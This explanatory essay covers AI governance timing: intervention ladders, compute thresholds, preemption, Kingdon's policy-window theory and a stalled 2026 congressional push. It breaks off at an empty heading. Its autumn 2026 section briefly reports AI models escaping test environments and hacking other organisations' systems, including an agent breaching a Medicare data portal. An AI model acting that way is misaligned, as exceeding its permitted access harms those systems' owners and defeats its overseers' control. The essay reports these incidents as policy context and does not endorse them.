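# Policy windows and the order of interventions in governing advanced AI

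## What is being governed, and what makes a policy feasible

AI governance is the attempt to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, public agencies, company policies and agreements between states. Its most contested part concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan an experiment, whereas older systems each did one job. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build large models of this kind, and Chinese companies are developing them too.

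A developer makes an advanced AI model by training a very large neural network on a broad collection of data, which requires many specialised chips, and then training it further on particular skills. The company's staff may use the model for some time before the company releases it. Governments can intervene at any of these stages, and the timing matters a good deal because a rule that applies only at release does not cover a model that the company never releases.

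Timing is a hard problem mainly because the technology moves fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. These are mostly software tasks, so the figure doesn't directly apply to other work, such as running a company. New York's governor first signed the state's frontier AI law in December 2025, and enforcement starts in January 2027. If the trend holds, models on the first day of enforcement will manage tasks more than ten times as long as on the day of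 signing.

Progress may also be speeding up. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with access to internal data estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI now does part of the research. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports the estimate's wide uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outside readers, including legislators, have to take much of the estimate on trust.

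### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York has enacted similar duties in its RAISE Act, but they do not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the statute's text in the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

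The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. As of 4 November 2026, the sitting Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on New York's AI safety law.

### A ladder of interventions

Governments have options of very different weight. Arranged by how much they burden the developer, they run roughly like this:

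1. Voluntary commitments. A company promises, say, to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, and no regulator can fine it for breaking the promise. The major developers had published safety frameworks of this kind before any state made them. California's legislature concluded, in the findings that open SB 53 (the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI laws), that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.
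2. Published safety plans. Here the law turns the promise into a duty. Under SB 53 a large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to cover how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone who stole the model would be after. The company still decides most of what the plan contains.
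3. Reports to government. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Large developers in California also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.
4. Audits. Someone outside the company examines the model, or checks whether the company did what it said. The European Commission's AI Office can request access to a model in order to evaluate it. SB 53 stops short of this, since a developer has to describe its approach to outside assessment but doesn't have to pass one.
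5. Licensing, or a power to block a release. With a licence, the developer waits until an agency approves. With a blocking power, the release goes ahead unless an agency steps in. Senate negotiators were drafting a blocking power in September 2026, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. The AI Office can already request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
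6. Limits on training. A government caps or halts the making of more capable models, for a fixed period or indefinitely. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, lists temporary and permanent pauses among the proposals on the table, along with controls on the inputs to AI.

New York's disclosure law for large frontier developers is a registration rule, though it can be mistaken for a licence. From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to list names, addresses, owners and contact details. The state does not judge whether the model is safe. The penalty is a thousand dollars for each day a company fails to file.

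Some proposals don't fit on a single rung. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down a system (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Maintaining that ability might cost developers fairly little, but if someone with the authority to use it did so, the burden would be about as heavy as any on the list.

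The American state laws sit mostly on the second and third rungs. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends that as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow and disclosure at least holds companies to their own commitments. But a company could disclose a weak plan, follow it and break no law. How much that matters depends partly on what happens after the disclosure.

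### Compute thresholds and preemption

A law about frontier models has to define them, and a court can't easily measure which models are "most capable". Lawmakers in California and New York instead used a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a model falls under a rule. Both states set it at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations. Later fine-tuning and other modifications count towards the total. The heavier duties fall only on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so a university lab or a start-up escapes most of the duties.

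SB 53's instructions for reviewing the definition suggest why the law uses computation. Officials must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Counting operations does reasonably well on all three. A test of dangerous abilities might address the actual concern better, but nobody can run it until the model exists.

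The training total becomes a less reliable stand-in for ability over time, though. Developers learn to get the same ability out of less training, and ability also depends on how much computation a model uses while it works on a task, which the training total doesn't include. *More compute, more capability*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes experiments in which raising the cap on that computation changed both the measured capability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. California's legislators seem to have expected some drift, since the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition, though the legislature would still have to change the number.

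Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Congress can replace state rules with an equally strict national one, or remove them and put very little in their place. Much of the American debate over AI law is about which of these a given bill would do. The Senate draft would override state AI laws while establishing a legal duty of care for developers and the power to block unsafe models. A House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

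President Trump's executive order of December 2025 also pushes towards a single national policy. It set up a task force to challenge state laws, since an executive order does not ordinarily override a state statute by itself. The White House argues that conflicting state rules would slow American companies down and let the most restrictive states set policy for the whole country. SB 53 takes a gentler approach, allowing California to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own.

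### Three tests of feasibility

From here on, feasibility means whether a government could adopt a policy, carry it out and keep it in force under the conditions of a given time, not whether it should. A policy can pass some of these three tests and fail others.

A policy's adoption depends on votes, signatures and how hard its opponents fight. Carrying it out takes staff, expertise, information, money and legal powers. To last, it must survive the courts, the next election, preemption and pressure from the companies it covers. It must also keep pace with the technology, since a rule can remain law for years after it has stopped applying to the models that matter.

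Suppose a legislature, a month after a frightening accident, forbids the release of any frontier model without a licence. The bill passes easily, but the agency responsible for licensing has lawyers and inspectors and nobody who can evaluate a model. The first application contains several hundred pages of test results, all produced by the applicant. If the agency approves it on the company's word, the licence is little more than a registration. If the agency holds the application until it has hired people who understand it, the legislature has imposed a halt that it never debated, and the companies have a decent argument to take to a judge or the next legislature. In both cases the law was feasible to adopt but not to execute, and in the second it may well not last.

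Nothing that stark has happened with frontier AI, but there are milder cases. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office in September 2026, nine months after she first signed the RAISE Act and a little over three months before enforcement, Spangler reported. The office has since opened registration, in November, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The governor also announced a university centre to help review the companies' safety frameworks, and the state wants it to draw on more than 80 researchers, 張 reported. A small office can probably keep a register and read incident reports, but deciding whether a model is safe enough to release would be a different job, which New York hasn't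 taken on.

The European Union deliberately made its rules for providers of the most advanced models binding a year before the Commission could penalise violations. The AI Office spent that year collecting information, talking with companies about compliance and building the structures it would need. It may not have built enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

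Another part of the same Act shows how problems with execution can make a policy less durable. The rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from those for general-purpose models, had come through years of negotiation and were due to apply from August 2026. But the technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were running late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules to as late as December 2027, depending on when both were ready.

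The tests can also conflict. Omitting funding from a bill may win votes but leave the agency unable to do its job. Voluntary commitments are about the easiest intervention to obtain, but they last only as long as the companies want to keep them.

All of these conditions change over time. A bill with no chance in spring can pass in autumn, during what the political scientist John Kingdon called a policy window. An office can grow from one full-time employee to fifty in two years. A threshold that suited the most advanced models when legislators chose it can later fail to cover the models they meant it to cover. So one question is how feasibility changes, and whether a government does better to act early or to wait.

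The order in which a government adopts policies also affects their feasibility. An incident-reporting law might train the staff and gather the evidence that a licensing agency would later need. But it might also persuade the public that the problem has been dealt with, and so reduce support for anything stricter. Both outcomes seem plausible, and which one a government gets may depend on what it did first.

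## How political attention opens and closes a policy window

A government can know about a problem for years and have a workable solution available, yet do nothing, and then act within weeks. John Kingdon tried to explain this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of US federal policymaking. His multiple streams theory is still one of the most widely used accounts of policy change. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book.

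Kingdon thought that noticing a problem, working out the options and choosing the best one are separate activities, often done by different people, and that they can happen in any order. Quite often, people work out a solution before officials notice a problem it could solve.

### Three streams and someone to join them

The problem stream consists of the conditions that people want government to do something about. Officials can attend to only a few at a time, and the size of a problem doesn't determine which ones. Statistics or a disaster can draw attention to a problem, though Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, note that even a major event may not hold attention on a crowded agenda unless it confirms a worry people already had. How people describe a problem also matters, because different descriptions call for different policies. Over about fifty years, people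 have seen tobacco as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a risk that adults were free to take, and as a public health epidemic. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, an early application of the theory to AI risk, add that people must regard the problem as government's business.

The policy stream holds the proposed solutions. Researchers, legislative staff, budget officials and lobbyists pass ideas around and revise them for years, a process Kingdon called softening. A proposal has a better chance if specialists think it would work and accept the values behind it, if the cost is tolerable, and if politicians and the public might accept it. The proposal that survives is often a reduced version of the original.

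The politics stream covers public mood, pressure from organised interests, and who holds office. Politicians sometimes change their minds, but often it takes an election to replace them.

A policy window is open while, at the same time, people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have both a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. According to a passage Hudson quotes in *Policy Windows*, the image comes from space flight, where a mission that misses its launch window has to wait until the alignment recurs.

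Someone still has to connect the problem to a proposal, and Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur. Policy entrepreneurs put time, energy and resources into a proposal and, once a problem has everyone's attention, persuade officials that the proposal is the answer to it. Political scientists call this coupling. The entrepreneur may be a senator or the head of a pressure group, and may have written the proposal with some other problem in mind. There is little alternative to using an existing proposal, because attention can move in a week and a serious bill can take years.

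Some policy windows open on a known date, with an election, an annual budget or the expiry of a statute. AI law already contains a few such dates. California's yearly review of its frontier model definition is one, and the three-year preemption in the House draft would bring the question back to Congress when it expired. Other windows open without notice, after an accident, a scandal or a sudden resignation. Politicians may not care much when a scheduled window opens, but a proposal's backers can prepare for it in advance.

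### How long attention lasts

The economist Anthony Downs offered a more pessimistic account in 1972, which he called the issue-attention cycle. Experts worry about a problem before the public does. Then an alarming event makes the public notice it, and people believe society can fix it quickly. Interest fades as they learn what the fix would cost and who would have to pay, and for a long time afterwards the issue gets only occasional attention. On this account, attention can collapse while the problem is as bad as ever. But Downs also expected the agencies and programmes created at the peak to outlast it, which is a reason to use a peak to set up an office rather than to issue a statement of concern.

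Downs thought the issue-attention cycle applied only to problems that hurt a minority of people and whose causes benefit many others. AI might fit that description now but no longer fit it if it disrupts most people's work.

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied policy change over longer periods. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) they described punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely moves for years and then changes a great deal in a short burst. In the quiet years, a small circle of officials, specialists and industry representatives runs the subject and shares a favourable view of it. Critics who can't win inside that circle try to change that view, or take the matter to a court, another committee or a state legislature. As attention grows, more people join in, which draws more attention.

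Nuclear power in the United States is their best-known case. An early burst of enthusiasm produced institutions that promoted the industry. The public later came to see nuclear power as a danger rather than as cheap, modern energy, and much of that change came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A burst of attention to AI could, like the early enthusiasm for nuclear power, lead to subsidies and protection for developers, an arrangement that might last for decades.

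These accounts give somewhat different advice, though both could be true of the same law. If Downs is right, advocates of regulation should hurry because interest will fade. Baumgartner and Jones's account implies that they should worry at least as much about what the law contains, because they may not get a chance to rewrite it for a long time.

### When disasters lead to law

The best evidence on sudden events comes from the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who defines a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, harmful and concentrated in a particular place. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they produce different kinds of politics. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, public outrage at the visible damage broke a fourteen-year deadlock over oil pollution, and Congress passed the Oil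 Pollution Act the following year.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field of policy. They can also mobilize interest groups. Some groups try to widen the issue, for example from one captain's mistake to the safety of all tankers, while others try to keep it narrow.

Natural disasters have a much weaker record of leading to prevention. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* found that in the United States they mostly produce relief money. The Stafford Act of 1988 set aside funds for mitigation (measures that reduce the damage from the next disaster), but only communities that had already suffered a disaster could get them. From 1988 to mid-1996, this spending came to less than 2 percent of general disaster relief. Congress didn't create an explicit programme for mitigation before disasters until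 2000. Yet a 2005 study estimated that every dollar spent on mitigation produced four dollars in benefits.

Birkland explains the gap by who focuses on the issue and when. After a flood or an earthquake, residents and local officials want to rebuild. That is the best time to build differently, but interest in doing so disappears. No mass movement campaigns for earthquake safety, so the subject returns to engineers and emergency planners. Politicians also get more credit for quick relief than for preventing damage.

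A government can end even a programme that seems to work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact in 1997 to help communities prepare for disasters. Seattle took part, and it suffered relatively little damage when an earthquake struck the region in early 2001, which supporters credited to the project. The Bush administration ended the programme that same year, calling it ineffective. Congress had never required it by law, few local champions fought for it, and the government's priorities changed after 11 September.

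An AI accident would probably be more like the oil spill than the earthquake, since there would often be a company to blame and organised groups ready to argue about it. But governments could easily respond with relief and no prevention again. After a large AI-assisted cyberattack, a government might compensate the victims, pay to repair hospitals' computers, and leave the rules for the next model unchanged.

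### Why windows close

Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarises Kingdon's account of why policy windows close. The problem may seem to have gone away, or people may decide that the effort is not making progress. The crisis may pass, a key official may leave, or people may fail to agree on a single alternative.

A weak law can be enough to cause the first of these, because politicians can point to it and move on. Failure has a similar effect, since people who have just spent months on a losing bill are reluctant to start again. Two of the others affected Project Impact. It was the initiative of the agency's director, James Lee Witt, who left with the Clinton administration, and then a far larger shock dominated the agenda.

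Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that policy windows can close before viable solutions have enough evidence behind them. This is a problem for AI because a regulator might need a year to find out whether a test of dangerous capabilities predicts anything useful, and political attention may not last that long. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows close before anyone uses them.

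### Writing the bill before anyone wants it

Whoever has a proposal ready therefore has a large advantage. The Substack writer gabsherm goes further in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026), arguing from three American cases that existing drafts and relationships almost entirely determine what a crisis law contains.

In 2008 the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal asking for money to buy troubled assets from banks. Officials had drafted it months earlier, according to gabsherm. The House voted down the first bill on 29 September, and Congress passed a much longer one four days later. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress took only weeks to pass the PATRIOT Act, which included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for some time. Legislation took longer after the SolarWinds hack became public in December 2020. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up,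 had published more than 80 recommendations nine months before then, and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew on them.

The cases are persuasive evidence that a finished draft is valuable, but they are all successes, so they don't show how many finished proposals never had a window. gabsherm also concedes that in each case the winning text came through relationships inside government, so an outside group with a good draft but no contacts on the relevant committee may be in a much weaker position. AI companies have been building those relationships too, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists.

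A ready proposal may also help to hold attention. Cairney and Zahariadis report the idea that policymakers may keep attending to a problem only when they know a solution exists. Politicians have little reason to keep talking publicly about a problem nobody can fix.

#### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The American drug law of 1962 illustrates the steps in order. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, at first mainly about prices, and introduced a bill in April 1961. Among other things, the bill would have limited drug patents and required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked. Since 1938 they had needed to show only that it was safe. The industry fought the bill, and by early summer 1962 senators had removed much of it in committee.

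Thalidomide, a sedative sold in West Germany from 1957, caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. The German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more evidence after she received the application in September 1960. Most Americans heard about this only on 15 July 1962, when the *Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page. The Senate passed a strengthened drug bill on 23 August, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the article.

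The window opened eight months after the drug was withdrawn in Germany, over harm that had mostly happened abroad. The newspaper story drew political attention, and Kefauver's staff and allies already had the text of a bill. Without a bill in progress, it's hard to see how Congress could have finished by October.

The new law only partly addressed the problem thalidomide had exposed, though. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the existing law had kept it off the market, but the company had given samples to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials. The new law addressed this by tightening control of drug trials and requiring patients' consent in most cases. But its most important change, requiring proof of effectiveness, addressed a different problem, since thalidomide did work as a sedative. Congress never restored Kefauver's patent limits.

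People still disagree about the results of requiring proof that new drugs work. The requirement became a foundation of modern drug regulation, but the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making them better on average. In AI policy, the worry is that lawmakers may respond to a crisis by enacting whatever proposals are already drafted, including measures that would not have prevented it.

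### Which events moved early AI policy

Most of this research concerns topics such as drugs, oil and floods. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied the streams theory to AI using 63 documents, about 2,300 pages in total, that the US government had listed as its key AI strategy papers for 2016 to 2020. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the events, problems, solutions and framings in them, then compared how often each appeared.

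Nearly 96 percent of the focusing events in the documents were economic, geopolitical or technical, such as another country's investment or an advance in performance. Forty documents mentioned at least one such event. Only ten mentioned a scandal, a disaster or a protest, even though the press had already reported wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and self-driving car crashes. The most common problem in the documents was the need to realise AI's benefits.

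Ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents but was the dominant theme in only 12, against 40 for innovation. It tended to appear in the introductions and get less attention in the recommendations. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream contained few workable ethical proposals. Schiff suggests that some went beyond what American policymakers would accept and that others lacked a known method. The Commerce Department, for instance, admitted in 2019 that it wasn't clear how to put social and ethical considerations into technical standards.

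Schiff acknowledges most of the study's limits. One person did all the coding, nearly all the documents came from executive agencies, and the definition of an event was loose enough to include computers winning at games. The study also counted expert warnings on the economic and technical side, though there were few of them. The period studied ends before ChatGPT's release, so the balance may be quite different now. Still, the result suggests that an AI incident can be well known to journalists and researchers without becoming a focusing event for the officials who write policy.

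### Recognising a window while it is open

The obvious objection to this theory is that a window is easy to identify afterwards. A scholar can say the streams came together if a bill passes and that they didn't if it fails. Because the theory fits either outcome, it doesn't explain why a bill passed or failed. Its heavy use of metaphor makes this worse, and a 2016 review quoted by DeLeo and colleagues found that researchers were defining the same terms differently.

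Scholars have responded by trying to make the theory testable. In *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer state its core claim as the hypothesis that a change in the agenda becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. They also explain how to test this in a case study, which requires establishing each condition separately from the outcome. Before checking whether the agenda changed, a researcher might record that an election had changed the government, that specialists had already accepted a worked-out proposal, and that a particular minister was promoting it. Cases where all the conditions were met but the agenda did not change then count against the theory.

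DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the theory and 334 that applied it. In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath (2025) proposes further hypotheses about how the streams behave under different kinds of uncertainty. These seem especially relevant to advanced AI, because experts dispute its risks.

This is a decent answer to the charge that the theory can never be wrong. The hypothesis covers only what makes an issue more likely to reach the agenda, and adopting a law takes further steps. An official in 2026 can use it as a rough checklist, asking whether a finished proposal exists and who would promote it, but can't use it to predict when a window will open.

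### Waiting for a warning shot

People who work on AI risk often talk about a "warning shot", an AI incident bad enough to frighten governments into acting but small enough to recover from. If disasters open policy windows, it can seem sensible to save effort until a warning shot happens.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international agreement close to impossible under present conditions, and that a crisis could change that. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked. But Wilkinson and colleagues don't recommend waiting idly for a crisis, since, in their view, crises speed up the use of existing institutions and rarely create new ones from nothing.

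Wilkinson and colleagues describe conditions in the 2007–08 financial crisis that an AI crisis might lack. The major economies suffered at the same time, which aligned their interests. Officials understood how the failure spread from bank to bank, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already in place to respond. An AI crisis, by contrast, might hit one country and benefit its rival, and AI companies would hold most of the data about what went wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the world's disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale, even though the pandemic harmed nearly everyone.

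The event could also be too large or too small to lead to a useful law. If the first undeniable disaster is a loss of control over a very capable system, or an engineered pandemic, society may not recover enough to pass one. Smaller incidents can be interpreted in several ways. When a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a power company, one person blames AI, another blames bad passwords, and a third blames a hostile state, and each probably has a different proposal ready.

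Congress also takes time to pass a law after a shock. About fifteen months passed between the disclosure of the SolarWinds hack and the reporting act. At the pace METR reports, AI models' time horizons would grow roughly eighteenfold in that time, and Congress would be legislating about models several generations old.

A catastrophe isn't strictly necessary either, at least for national and state laws. The European Union, California and New York all enacted their rules for frontier developers without one. Those rules are mostly lighter measures, so heavier ones, such as licensing or a cap on training, may still need a shock. That is a reason to have the heavier proposals ready, but not a good reason to hold back the lighter ones.

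Wilkinson and colleagues recommend treaty texts that governments could adopt quickly, emergency powers with trigger conditions defined in advance, and a formal crisis role for the AI security institutes. Plans like these would need regular revision, because a response drafted around the models of early 2026 might well name the wrong compute threshold or the wrong companies by the time it was used.

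## The United States Congress in autumn 2026

Congress already had bills waiting when a burst of attention to AI risk reached it in September 2026, but it had passed none of them by the midterm elections on 3 November. The episode is a useful test of Kingdon's theory because politicians stated their positions in mid-September, before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers can therefore judge each stream separately from the result, as Herweg and colleagues recommend.

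### Hacking agents and a resignation

Much of the attention came from what AI companies disclosed about their own models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which their models also got beyond the intended limits. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

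The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Several other current and former employees of the two companies publicly expressed similar fears. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that within about a week, new bipartisan efforts to regulate AI had appeared in Congress and older ones had revived.

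The hacks and Coxon's warning were not much like Birkland's focusing events, such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which do harm that people can see in a particular place. The hacks did limited damage that few people noticed, and the warning was about something that hasn't happened. The two triggers also raised different problems. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders about the hacks as a danger to the country's computer systems, whereas Coxon was talking about the end of humanity. Opponents of regulation could dismiss the second problem and say very little about the first, which is roughly what they did.

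### A promising bill stalls

The bill most likely to become law was one that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Thune, as majority leader, largely controls what the Senate votes on. Gold reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026), and a day later described arguments over how far it should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns and wasn't part of the negotiations.

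The negotiators hadn't released a text. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), relying on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, described a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against causing harm. Senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking those precautions. The draft also included the power to block unsafe models and the override of state laws that Stan reported.

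On 14 September President Trump called the whole issue a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Thune wasn't sure that his own bill would gain any support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His deputy, John Barrasso, didn't think any solution was far enough along to get a vote.

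Other members tried to get around the main talks. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on a bill they had introduced in 2025. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask on 16 September for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. His bill would require an AI "kill switch" controlled by the companies. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that anything more ambitious was impossible before the midterms and unlikely in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new Congress.

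Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main safety proposals with named sponsors included one that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed at the end of the month.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune (Senate draft) | Reasonable precautions against harm | Commerce secretary |
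| Obernolte and Trahan (FRONTIER Act) | Published safety frameworks | Commerce Department |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Testing of advanced AI, including for loss of control | Energy Department |
| Lieu and Moran | A kill switch in powerful models | Department of Homeland Security, which could order shutdowns |
| Kennedy | A kill switch | The companies |
| Warner | Access to models at least 45 days before release | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |

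Most of these sponsors wanted someone to be able to test or stop a dangerous model, but they hadn't agreed on who. The candidates included three federal departments and the companies themselves. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) that senators already expected his, Kennedy's and Hawley's proposals not to advance.

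### 29 September

The main talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said the two parties hadn't agreed on the bill, so any markup (the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it) would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

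Warner then asked for unanimous consent to pass a new bill that didn't yet have a number. Under the bill, an AI Safety Board would set enforceable technical standards, and developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as he could. Cruz objected, which was enough to block the request.

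Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported Cruz's reasons. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also said federal standards had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress shouldn't legislate hastily. But he said he shared the safety concerns and was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk.

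The same day, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Roll Call calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company is supposed to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release, and to have a separate internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the companies also promised to work to stop their models from hacking into other systems.

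The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and its text says it may make sense to write the steps into law at some point. As written, the outside audit it calls for goes further than California's SB 53, but a company could hire a friendly auditor, or skip the audit, without penalty.

### Reading the streams

Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, meaning the subjects officials are paying serious attention to, from the shorter decision agenda, meaning the subjects they are about to decide on. A strong problem stream can put an issue on the governmental agenda, but an issue usually needs all three streams to reach the decision agenda. AI safety was on the governmental agenda by mid-September, but Barrasso's remark about votes indicates that it was not on the decision agenda.

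In the problem stream, concern about AI was widespread, though less so among the people who mattered most. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they hadn't discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September. Johnson and Trump focused on the extinction warnings, which they found easy to ridicule. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write its own rules first.

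In autumn 2026 the policy stream held several competing Senate bills, and none had yet displaced the others. Thune and Klobuchar's built on a bill that had cleared committee in the previous Congress. In 1962, Congress had only one existing text to strengthen, Kefauver's drug bill. The argument gabsherm makes for preparing bills in advance leaves out cases like Hawley and Blumenthal's. They had a finished bill, a frightening event to attach it to and support from both parties, but they didn't get a vote.

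The politics stream was the weakest. The president and the Speaker both opposed regulation, and an election was weeks away. Industry opposition would normally be another obstacle, but several company heads were publicly asking for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their plea as running into political intransigence in Washington. It's hard to know how much weight to give those requests, because a company can ask for regulation in general while fighting each particular bill. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife also gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

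The result fits the theory, since one stream was strong, the other two weren't ready, and no law passed. But anyone who had read the president's posts that week could have predicted the same result. The theory is more useful for separating two kinds of failure. If the policy stream had been the only problem, more drafting and bargaining might have produced a law by Christmas. Because the politics stream was also blocked, even a perfect draft would probably have failed.

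### What stopped a statute

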